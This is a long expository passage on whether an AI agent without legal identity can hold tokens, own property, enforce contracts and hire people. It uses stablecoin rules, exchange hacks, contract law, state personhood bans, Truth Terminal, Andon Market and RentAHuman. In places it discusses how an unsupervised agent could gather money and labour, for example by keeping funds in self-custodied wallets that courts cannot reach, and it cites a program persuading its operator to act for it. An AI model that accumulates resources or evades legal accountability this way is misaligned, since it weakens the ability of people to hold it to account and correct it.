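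FATF cannot pass laws, and countries apply its standards unevenly. Its 2025 review rated 40 of 138 jurisdictions "largely compliant" with its standards for cryptocurrency. Large exchanges have been lax too. Until August 2021, Binance, the biggest exchange, let customers trade after giving little more than an email address. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) recounts that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in 2023 to a felony linked to failing to prevent money laundering on the exchange, and that President Trump later pardoned him.

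The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, bans anonymous accounts at banks and cryptocurrency firms. It also bars those firms from offering accounts that hide transactions, including through coins designed for anonymity. People may still use self-custodied wallets, but when a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and their own wallet, a separate EU regulation already requires the exchange to verify that the customer controls the wallet.

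In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 regulates stablecoin issuers and takes effect by January 18, 2027. It brings them under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. Issuers must identify their account holders, comply with sanctions and be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Someone who only receives a token from another wallet does not become the issuer's customer, so the duty to identify does not cover them. Federal agencies have been working out the detailed rules during 2026.

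The identity check applies again when someone converts stablecoins into bank money. Circle redeems its USDC directly only for businesses it has verified, and an exchange that pays out dollars sends them to a customer's bank account. If the agent pays a supplier in tokens, the supplier can convert them using its own legal identity, though it may have to explain where they came from. The agent itself may then never face the check. As more suppliers accept stablecoins, this barrier rules out fewer of the agent's purchases.

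Staying in stablecoins is also risky, because the issuer can freeze them. A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address has, and the contract includes a list of blocked addresses. When the issuer adds an address to the list, the contract rejects every transfer from it, even one validly signed with the holder's secret key. The issuer can do this without knowing who the holder is. Unlike a human, an agent without legal identity cannot come forward and contest a freeze it considers mistaken, in court or otherwise.

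Bitcoin and ether have no issuer and no list of blocked addresses. An agent can avoid the risk of a freeze by holding them, but their dollar value fluctuates, and the agent faces the same identity checks when it tries to exchange them for bank money.

### The Bybit and Binance thefts

Two record thefts gave hackers plenty of money, but no bank would accept their identities. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes that theft to the same North Korean unit, known as TraderTraitor.

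Almost everything the Bybit thieves took was ether or tokens linked to it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported on March 4, 2025, that they had converted 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin within eleven days of the theft, and that the industry had frozen only 3% of the money. By late April, 3.8% was frozen and investigators had lost track of about 28%.

The Binance thieves also took large amounts of stablecoins but quickly lost most of them. They emptied the exchange's wallets mostly within about 20 minutes. Tether, issuer of the largest stablecoin, froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reported that TRM's head of policy put the total frozen at about $2.4 billion after roughly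 an hour. By early the next day, Binance put it at around $3 billion, according to Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*.

Three weeks later, the blockchain analytics firm Elliptic counted $2.85 billion frozen or seized, out of a loss it valued at $6.43 billion. That 44% is more than ten times the share at Bybit. Much of the difference comes from which tokens the thieves were holding, because issuers could act only on tokens they controlled.

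Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) gives Elliptic's figures for the rest. About $2.35 billion was still in addresses linked to the theft, mainly in ether and bitcoin. Between November 17 and 20 the thieves moved ether worth $860 million, mostly to new addresses, and converted about $70 million of it into bitcoin. The 18,270 bitcoin they had taken directly from Binance had not moved. Elliptic found few signs that they had turned the loot into cash. However, the frozen money and the money in known addresses total $5.2 billion, so about $1.2 billion of the loss is in neither group.

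Freezing money does not return it to its owner. One independent investigator estimated that only about $32 million, or 0.5% of the loss, had been recovered by then, and moving it required a vote by the organisation that governs the blockchain where it was held. Binance used its own money and insurance funds to replace its customers' assets.

Binance also obtained an order from an Abu Dhabi court on November 18 that freezes up to $6.5 billion in assets across about 26,000 addresses. Binance's lawyers can notify the holders through the blockchain, so the court can act against a wallet without knowing who controls it. Such orders can affect an agent with no legal identity, even though it has no right to ask the same court for help.

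The thieves faced a greater risk of having their tokens frozen than an agent with honestly earned money would. Binance raised the alarm within minutes, and analytics firms tracked the stolen tokens from one address to the next. If nobody complains about an agent's money, issuers have little reason to look at its wallet.

In another respect the comparison is too favourable to the agent, because the suspected thieves work for a state, which has officials, trading companies and years of practice at getting round sanctions. South Korea's spy agency estimated in 2022 that North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency and other virtual assets over five years, and experts told the Associated Press that such thefts help to fund the country's nuclear programme. North Korea would be unlikely to keep stealing tokens if it could never spend them. Identity checks and freezes have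 slowed it down and deprived it of a large part of what it stole, but it can also use people and companies that have legal identities.

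## Owning property and enforcing contracts

An agent that keeps its money in tokens may never face a bank's identity check, but it still has to receive what it pays for and keep it. The lawyer Hoppe observes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026) that AI can manage assets and enter transactions, but cannot own the assets or be sued when the transactions collapse.

### Control and ownership

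Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls its tokens, even if they stole the key. But ownership is a legal right against everyone else, so an owner who has lost control of a thing can still ask a court to order its return.

If an intruder copies a human trader's key and moves $50,000 in stablecoins to another address, the trader still owns the tokens. She can ask the issuer to freeze them and ask a court for an order against whoever holds them, as Binance did. If the victim is an agent with no principal, nobody can make those requests as the owner. The intruder may not even be guilty of theft, which usually means taking property that belongs to another person. Breaking into the computer that stored the key is a separate crime, but its victim is the computer's owner.

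A 2022 addition to the US Uniform Commercial Code, which more than half of the states have adopted, attaches legal consequences to control of a token. A person has control if they can enjoy nearly all of the token's benefit, keep others from doing so, transfer it, and show that they have these powers. A human can show this with a cryptographic key, without giving a name. An agent could meet every technical condition and still fail the test, because it applies only to a "person".

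Other kinds of property depend more on the law recognising the recipient. American courts generally treat a deed to land as void if the recipient does not legally exist when the seller hands it over, for example because the buyer has died or is a company not yet formed. Courts sometimes uphold the deed if the company is formed later. A deed to a software agent would presumably be void too. If the agent had paid $200,000 for a warehouse, the seller would have the money and still own the warehouse. The seller might owe a refund, but only to a person entitled to claim it.

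Shares raise the same problem. A company normally gives dividends and voting rights to the person listed in its share register. An agent cannot replace the seller in the register, so the seller would normally remain the shareholder after an attempted transfer.

Courts have already ruled on gifts to recipients that cannot own property. Thelma Russell left her estate to a friend and her dog. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California held that the gift to the dog was void, and the dog's half went to Russell's niece.

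An agent can use some of what it buys without legally owning it. If it buys a data file, it can copy and use the file without a court's help. Legal ownership matters more for a computer, which the agent can use remotely but which sits in somebody's building. If the hosting company sells the computer, the agent has no title with which to demand it back.

### How software can bind a person to a contract

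Software has placed orders for decades, and the law has long treated those orders as binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), drafted in 1999, is law in every American state except New York, which has its own statute. Section 14 allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that a person uses to act without human review at the time.

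The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw that such programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly, but they did not make the program a party to the contract. Under a federal statute of 2000, a contract made by an electronic agent is valid as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

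In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not by itself release that person. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

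A Singapore case shows how courts can treat contracts made by software. In April 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Because the software on both sides had followed fixed rules, the judges asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known. They found that he had not known of any mistake by the buyers, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. This method suits a program with fixed rules much better than a modern agent, whose developer may not know what it will offer.

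Companies have also tried without success to treat their software as a separate party. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

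The word "agent" can mislead here, because an agent in law is a person. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law that courts often consult, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other tool. A contract made through a program therefore binds the user and gives the program no rights. UETA leads to the same result by different reasoning.

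### If nobody used the software

Under these rules, a sale by software is enforceable only if a court can attribute it to a person. If the agent has been abandoned, a court could consider the developer who built it, the person who first ran it, the owner of the computer it now runs on, or whoever supplied its money. Perhaps none of them wanted the order. The developer, for example, could reply that she stopped using the program a year earlier.

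A court would probably work hard to find someone legally responsible for the agent when it has injured a person who needs compensation. It has less reason to do so when the agent has lost money that nobody has claimed. If no one qualifies as the other party to the agent's deal, there is no contract, because a contract needs at least two parties. The person whose money the agent spent, though not the agent itself, might still recover it from a seller who gave nothing in return, since courts can order repayment without a contract.

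The ownership of money the agent had earned itself is less clear. A court might treat the tokens as abandoned property, which can go to a finder or the state, or might trace them to the developer. Courts accept that some things on a blockchain have no owner. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Treasury could not sanction certain smart contracts behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The court decided that the contracts were not property because nobody could alter them or exclude others from using them. An agent's tokens are different, because whoever has the key can exclude everyone else.

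A human can sign a contract on the agent's behalf, but does so at their own risk. Under the Restatement, someone who makes a contract for a principal they know does not legally exist normally becomes a party to it. The human and the seller can then sue each other.

### A $50,000 order that never arrives

Suppose an agent pays a dealer $50,000 in stablecoins for a server and arranges delivery to a hosting company. The dealer sends nothing and stops replying.

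If the agent works for a small American company, the company is the buyer, and it has several remedies:

1. Cancel. The company can cancel the order and demand its $50,000 back.
2. Replace. If a comparable server costs $58,000 elsewhere, the company can buy it and also claim the extra $8,000.
3. Sue. The amount is too large for most small-claims courts, so the company will probably need a lawyer. It generally has four years to begin.
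4. Collect. If the dealer ignores the judgment, the company can ask the court to seize money from the dealer's bank account or property from its warehouse.

The company may still lose its money. The dealer could be bankrupt, abroad or operating under a false name, and a lawyer could cost more than a realistic settlement. But the possibility of a lawsuit also affects dealers who are never sued, because an established dealer has a bank account and a warehouse to lose.

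An agent with no principal could not file a legal complaint as a plaintiff, even if it could write a better one than a company's lawyer. A court needs a party with the capacity to sue. When a macaque photographed itself, an animal rights organisation had to bring the copyright claim in the animal's name. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2018 because the copyright statute did not authorise animals to sue.

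In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines AI agents as "consumers of law" and gives a similar example. An agent buys market data, the provider does not deliver, and the agent files suit to enforce the contract or get a refund. Kolt acknowledges significant legal obstacles. But Kolt's agents work for a startup with a human founder, and the startup could bring that case in its own name today. An agent with no startup behind it faces far greater obstacles.

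An agent without a principal will also usually have to pay in advance, because a dealer that ships first cannot sue the agent for an unpaid bill.

An agent can partly make up for the missing remedy by spending more. Suppose a share *p* of dealers fail to deliver, and a buyer recovers a share *r* of its payment from each of those. If the buyer keeps trying until a server arrives, its average cost is:

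price × [1 + (1 − *r*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose one dealer in five cheats, and a buyer keeps paying new dealers until one delivers a $50,000 server. A company that recovers 60% of its losses to cheating pays $55,000 on average. The agent recovers nothing, so it pays $62,500 on average, which is expensive but affordable for a rich agent. If dealers learn that the agent cannot sue and four in five decide to cheat, its average cost rises to $250,000, and each further increase in cheating raises it steeply.

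Splitting the order reduces the risk for some goods. An agent that rents computing power can pay $500 a day for 100 days and never risk more than one payment at a time. It cannot buy a single server this way, because a server cannot be delivered in parts. The agent can also favour dealers with a good reputation, but that only helps if the dealer cares what a buyer without legal identity reports.

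### Escrow and smart contracts

With escrow, a third party holds the $50,000 and pays the dealer only after delivery. A commercial escrow service would usually want to identify both sides first. If it paid the dealer too early, the company in the example could sue it, but an agent could not. The agent would therefore be relying on the honesty of the escrow service instead of the dealer's.

A smart contract can hold an agent's payment for a server without involving a company. The agent deposits $50,000, and the code pays the dealer if somebody confirms delivery within 30 days and otherwise refunds the agent. It is hard to choose who confirms. An agent with sole power to confirm could take the server and wait for its refund, while a dealer with that power could collect the money without delivering.

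In one common solution, the agent, the dealer and an arbitrator each hold a key, and any two of them can release the money. The agent and the dealer sign together if the sale goes well, and the arbitrator decides if they disagree. This greatly improves the agent's position, because neither the dealer nor the arbitrator can take the deposit alone. They can still take it together, and the agent could not sue them. A courier's tracking data could replace the arbitrator, but it would show only that a box arrived, not that it contained a working server.

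Another design replaces the arbitrator with extra deposits. The buyer and dealer each add, say, $50,000, and the code returns the deposits only if both confirm that the sale is complete. A dealer who keeps the server then loses more than it gains. But the agent has to tie up $100,000 to buy a $50,000 machine, and a stubborn dealer can hurt the agent by refusing to confirm.

The table shows how much code can do for different promises.

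| Promise | Can code enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange one token for another | Yes | Both transfers go through together or neither does |
| Refund an unclaimed deposit after a deadline | Yes | The blockchain records the deposit and the time |
| Deliver a file that passes an exact test | Often | The seller can prove that the file passes before payment |
| Repay a loan | Only up to the collateral | The code can sell deposited tokens but cannot pursue the borrower for more |
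| Ship a working server | Only with outside information | Somebody must inspect the machine |
| Write a good report | Only with outside information | Somebody must judge its quality |
| Keep a secret | Hardly | The code cannot detect a leak or undo it |
| Transfer land | No, unless the land registry accepts the transfer | The official register determines or records who owns it |

Programmers demonstrated the case in the third row in 2016. Gregory Maxwell offered 0.1 bitcoin for the solution to a large Sudoku puzzle. Sean Bowe encrypted his solution and proved mathematically that it was correct without revealing it. The blockchain's rules released the bitcoin to him only if he published the number that decrypted the solution. Neither man had to trust the other, and either could have been a program. The method works because a computer can check a Sudoku solution completely, and it would not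 work for legal advice because a computer cannot check usefulness that way.

Smart contracts let an agent without legal identity safely buy much more than one-cent web pages, mainly tokens and digital goods whose quality a program can test. The agent still cannot safely buy land, machines or most human work unless a person inspects them.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have written AI's existing lack of legal personhood into statute. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count bills in 12 states since 2022 and four that became law. Idaho passed the first in 2022, and its law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

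Tennessee is the fourth, although sources conflict on whether its bill has become law. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, listed the bill as still pending, but the legislative tracker FastDemocracy shows that it became Public Chapter 781 in April. The law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person". Corporations and other organisations still count as persons, according to LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837*.

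Other states have not got as far. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, and its sponsor may try again (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). It would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

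These laws make little immediate difference to a software agent, which already could not own land or sue. Alexander and Caviola expect them mainly to affect judges, who might otherwise extend personhood to AI case by case. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, warns that this could happen by analogy with business corporations, which have legal rights.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. All assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" a system would belong to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. An AI system could not bear liability either. The owner or user who directed it would be responsible for harm, and its developer could also be liable for a defect.

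Under this rule, if investigators traced the abandoned agent in the missing server example to its developer, she could claim the $50,000 from the dealer. She might also have to answer for harm the agent had caused. But the bill does not rank developers, deployers and operators, who may be three different people. The money would also have no known claimant if nobody could identify any of them.

The bill's ban on "controlling" property would not stop a software agent from using a secret key, and the blockchain would still accept the agent's signature. In practice, the bill would affect disputes before Ohio courts and dealings with firms that obey those courts.

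Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced HB 469 in September 2025, and a House committee held three hearings by mid-November. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters and the technology industry group TechNet as an opponent. The official record shows no committee vote. In November 2026, Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules before lawmakers' December deadline. If HB 469 does not pass before the two-year legislature ends, it lapses, and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

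### Arguments over these laws

The most practical argument for the laws concerns liability. Claggett, quoted in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." Kalantry warns in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025) that if an AI system were a legal person, like a corporation, an injured customer might be able to sue only the system and not the company that built it. Unlike a corporation, the system might have no assets to pay with.

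Some scholars would require an AI person to have money, insurance or a bond to pay for any harm it causes. Kalantry replies that nobody can guarantee that the developer will provide enough, especially when the possible harm is unknown. Courts can sometimes make a corporation's owners pay, but they seldom do. Kalantry therefore opposes AI personhood for now, but also criticises the reasons legislators in Idaho and Utah gave for banning it. Those legislators tied personhood to being genetically human, although both states grant it to corporations.

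A second reason for the bans is the concern that AI could gain too much power. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Their concerns include corporations run by machines and the loss of control over AI. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans, accept that a powerful AI might use property and contract rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, but add that it might do so without legal status. An AI could plainly accumulate tokens this way, because a wallet needs no legal owner. Legal status would, however, remove a real obstacle to owning land and shares and to making enforceable long-term contracts.

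The case against the bans starts from the same worry about uncontrolled agents. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the legal system hold them accountable. An agent with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by threatening to take those resources away. Alexander and Caviola point out that corporations also respond to fines without being conscious, although the threat works through the humans who run them.

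This argument holds only if courts can reach the agent's assets. A judge can order a bank to pay a fine from an agent's account, but cannot take bitcoin from a self-custodied wallet without the key or help from whoever has it. An agent that expected to break the law could keep its money in such a wallet, so property rights would deter it only if it also had valuable assets that a court could reach. Nobody has yet shown that the prospect of such losses changes how an AI system behaves. Alexander and Caviola want small-scale trials before anyone decides.

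Rost objects that the bans are permanent. None of the laws he examined expires or requires a review when the evidence changes, and none distinguishes current systems from later ones. He suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have required lawmakers to renew it after ten years. Courts may also rule on Utah's law, which the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged on the ground that the legislature intruded on the judges' role.

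Lawmakers who mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software could pass a narrower law. Kalantry describes one in California that bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. It protects injured people but leaves open what AI systems may own in future. It also does not cover who owns an abandoned agent's money, which HB 469 would address.

### Truth Terminal's money

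The best-known AI "millionaire" is Terminal of Truths, also called Truth Terminal. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it from an open language model and let it post on X in 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen enjoyed the posts and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Schmidt, in *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*, stresses that the money went to an AI, not to a company or human. An anonymous developer later created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT and sent some to the program's wallet. Schmidt puts the holdings at $1.5 million and concludes that digital actors can now own assets.

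The wallet received the money, but the program could not legally own it, because a gift needs a recipient capable of accepting it. The natural reading is that Andreessen gave the bitcoin to Ayrey for the project, and that the tokens in the wallets are also legally Ayrey's. Truth Terminal could not sue him if he spent them on a house, and he would be the one to go to court if a thief took them.

Ayrey also took an active part in running Truth Terminal, beyond having his name on the paperwork. In Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the interviewer calls him the "human operator", and he describes selecting among branches of the model's output and steering it towards new ones. He also says that the program persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. Such influence can be very useful to an agent, but it lasts only as long as the human cooperates.

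Ayrey has since set up a foundation to hold the program's assets. A foundation is a legal person, so it can own the tokens and outlive its founder. Its assets are separate from his, which can protect them if creditors pursue him or he changes his mind. The people who run it owe their duties to the foundation and its stated purpose. If they sold the tokens and switched Truth Terminal off, the program would have no right to object, and only a regulator or another person with standing could take them to court.

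## Hiring people

An agent can pay a person for a single task, such as photographing a building for $10, or employ someone who works every week, follows instructions and earns a wage. Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could pay humans to do physical work for them covers both, but employment is much harder for an agent without legal identity.

### What the law asks of an employer

A shop in San Francisco that hires an assistant at $1,000 a week needs a federal tax number and must register with California's Employment Development Department soon after it starts paying wages. Within three business days of the assistant's first day, someone acting for the shop must examine documents that prove the assistant's identity and right to work, and sign a federal form under penalty of perjury. The shop withholds $76.50 from each week's pay for Social Security and Medicare and adds another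 $76.50 of its own. It also withholds income tax and a state insurance contribution. California requires even a business with one employee to carry workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work regardless of who was at fault.

| Duty | Does it need a legal person? | Does it need a human being? |
|---|---|---|
| Register as an employer | Yes, as the holder of the tax number | Yes, the "responsible party" must be an individual |
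| Withhold and pay tax | Yes, as the taxpayer | Yes, to sign the returns, though software can prepare them |
| Check the right to work | Yes, as the employer named on the form | Yes, to examine the documents and sign |
| Insure against injury | Yes, as the policyholder | Only to sign for a company |
| Pay the wages owed | Yes, as the debtor | No, software can send the money |
| Answer for an injury or unlawful dismissal | Yes, as the defendant | No, a company can be the defendant |

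Every row of this table requires a legal person, although software could do most of the daily work and payroll companies already automate much of it. Some of the humans involved also risk personal liability. If a company withholds tax and keeps it, the Internal Revenue Service can recover the full amount from an officer or employee who wilfully failed to hand it over.

An agent could ignore these duties and send someone $1,000 in stablecoins every week. Many human employers pay cash off the books, sometimes for years, so this would probably attract some workers. They would have no payslip to show a landlord and nobody to sue if their last week went unpaid. California has a fund for injured workers whose employers had no insurance, but a worker normally has to win an award against the employer first. The agent would therefore have fewer people to choose from, and the more careful ones would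 want higher pay.

### Andon Market

The best-known test of an AI as a boss is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents behave in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to open a store and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It posted job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire, according to a company post quoted by Blooloop. By August it had picked three employees.

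The shop's contracts were not in the AI agent's name. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Axel Backlund said that he and his co-founder, Lukas Petersson, had signed the lease. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now."

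In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory and that Luna kept forgiving the lateness. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna then proposed a formal warning, and later dismissal. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna thought a human should have the dismissal conversation.

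Andon Labs bore the obligations that came with Luna's decisions. Luna could not have hired a candidate the company rejected. Any claim the dismissed employee had for unpaid wages would be against Andon Labs. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, including changes to staff schedules, and consulting "the Board" when its tools break or the strategy is unclear. Andon Labs can withdraw this wide authority at any time.

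The company can also replace the model acting as manager without affecting the employment contracts, because no model was ever a party to them. Reports from August differ on which Claude model Luna was using. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December a tablet in the shop displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do much of a manager's work, though perhaps not very well. Petersson said a human would have dismissed the employee much sooner, the shop had not made a profit by August, and one of its workers described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". It also shows that people will work under an AI manager when a company guarantees their wages. It could not show whether they would do so without the company, since Andon Labs was the employer throughout.

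### How RentAHuman works

Buying a single task avoids most of the duties in the table. A customer does not withhold tax from an independent contractor's fee or fill in the right-to-work form, and a $25 payment is far below the amount a business must report to the tax authorities.

RentAHuman, a marketplace that launched in February 2026, lets both AI agents and people hire humans for tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes three ways to use it. People can use the website, while software can use either a programming interface, with a key that the platform issues, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models operate external tools.

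An agent that needs to check whether a shop in Lisbon is still open could search for workers by location, skill and hourly rate, and book one directly. It could also post a listing, which the site calls a bounty, with a price, the number of workers needed and the proof required. The agent puts the money into escrow by card or in USDC, according to API Evangelist. The worker sends a photograph of the shop, and the site releases the payment once the task is complete.

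Because the platform accepts USDC, an agent may be able to pay for human work with just a self-custodied wallet. It still needs an account with the platform, a company that can refuse or close accounts. Neither study of the site tested whether an agent with no principal could open an account and complete a purchase.

Workers learn little about their customers. A worker's profile can include a badge for verified identity, but the field describing the customer read "human" in 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, including every listing posted through the programming interface or MCP.

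### What the listings offered

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all the publicly visible listings on February 20 and found 303, of which 168 were still open. The homepage then advertised 12,049 "total bounties". That number probably counts workers wanted, since one listing can ask for hundreds of people to follow a social media account, and the places in the 303 listings add up to exactly 12,049. The platform was by then reporting 539,000 registered workers, or more than 1,700 for every listing. Registration figures are easy to inflate, but a shortage of willing people does not seem to be keeping this market small.

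The listings paid between $1 and $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke listings priced at around $1 million. The median was $25, and more than a third paid less than $10. Over nine in ten allowed remote work.

People using the website posted 204 of the listings. Another 52 came through the programming interface and 47 through MCP, so software channels accounted for 99, or about a third. One MCP account, with "Claude" among its display names, posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart. Another account asked for someone to deliver an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. A third account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." That listing received 31 applications.

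A human may have written any of these listings, since people can use the programming interface themselves or tell an assistant to post for them. The share of listings from software channels fell to about a quarter after the launch week, perhaps because early users were trying out the idea.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined what evidence customers wanted that a worker had finished. The May 31 sample contained 981 listings, of which 980 came from RentAHuman and one from a competitor. Another competitor had no listings. After removing advertisements and other posts with no request for work, YeckehZaare had 779 tasks, 404 of which customers had already cancelled.

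Of the 779 tasks, 48.5% required the worker to do something in the physical world. Customers asked for a photograph in 37.1% of tasks, something that identified the worker in 30.9%, a video in 26.6%, and the use of the worker's own online account in 24.4%. About a fifth of tasks required work or evidence on more than one occasion. 56.2% of tasks scored 4 or 5 on YeckehZaare's scale from 0 to 5, which combines the number of demands with how much they expose the worker. YeckehZaare chose the scale without asking workers, so the individual demands are more informative than the score.

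The site's labels attributed 71 of these tasks to an agent or bot, and the competitor's single listing brought the total to 72, or about 9%. This figure is not comparable with the one-third share reported for February, because the earlier study counted technical channels, while these labels come from users or the platform. In February, the labels missed nearly every listing posted by software. The 72 tasks appeared under only 20 names. Three quarters of them required physical action, compared with 44.7% of tasks with a human label, which fits the idea that agents mostly need help with what they cannot do on a computer. But one category, research fieldwork, explains much of the gap, and YeckehZaare treats the idea as a hypothesis.

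Both studies describe advertisements, many of which may never have led to paid work. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker as hired. When a customer takes work without paying, the worker has little remedy, whether the customer is a person or a program. An honest agent could suffer for such customers' conduct if workers start to insist on knowing who is paying.

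### Which work can be split into tasks

Paying people by the task suits work that is short, easy to check and separate from other work, such as finding out whether a shop is open. The worker needs no background knowledge, a photograph is enough proof, and a failure costs the agent one more fee. Asking for photographs and videos partly makes up for the agent's inability to enforce a contract, because the agent can withhold payment until it has seen the evidence.

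Continuous work is harder to buy this way. If an agent ran a shop like Andon Market without a company, it might divide a 40-hour week into one-hour bookings, each with a different worker. If each worker turned up 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of covering every hour would be only about 13%. Booking two people for each hour would raise it to about 90% but double the wage bill. The agent could therefore pay for more reliability, but every additional worker would also need instructions and access to the premises and the stock.

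Rebooking the best workers would be cheaper, but the law might then treat the arrangement as employment. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring business can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual line of business, and has an independent trade. A shop assistant fails at least the second condition, whatever the booking is called. The agent would then have an employer's duties, which only a legal person can perform.

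Confidential work is a worse fit because twice as many people would know the secret, and the agent could not sue any of them for revealing it. The agent could divide a project so that nobody saw the whole, but only if the parts make sense separately. A bonus for continued silence would help only while the agent could detect a leak and the bonus was worth more than the secret.

Much skilled work depends on promises. An engineer who spends six months redesigning a cooling system has to learn the equipment and turn down other jobs. To reassure the engineer about money, the agent could pay weekly and lock several months' fees in a smart contract, but it could not sponsor a visa or provide employer's insurance. In the United States, a freelancer normally keeps the copyright in a design or program unless a written agreement transfers it, and an agent with no legal identity cannot receive the transfer.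 The agent might be able to use its copy but could not stop the engineer from selling the same work elsewhere.

These obstacles do not rule out buying long or skilled work. Some anonymously run cryptocurrency projects have paid developers for long periods. But those developers could assume that a human ran the project and might one day be found, and many had the skills to find another job quickly if the payments stopped.

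### Contractors and platforms

One reply is that large businesses already rely on contractors. Ride-hailing companies carry millions of passengers with drivers they do not employ. In 2020, Uber and other gig companies spent more than $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them classify drivers as independent contractors. KQED explains that this classification exempted the companies from state rules on the minimum wage, overtime and workers' compensation.

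A business can obtain a great deal of labour without employing the people who supply it, as the reply says. But Proposition 22 changed the duties of a company that already existed in law. It requires the company to have a written agreement with each driver and to provide accident insurance. Uber also has tens of thousands of ordinary employees, it can rely on bank accounts, insurers and courts, and a driver with a complaint knows which company to sue.

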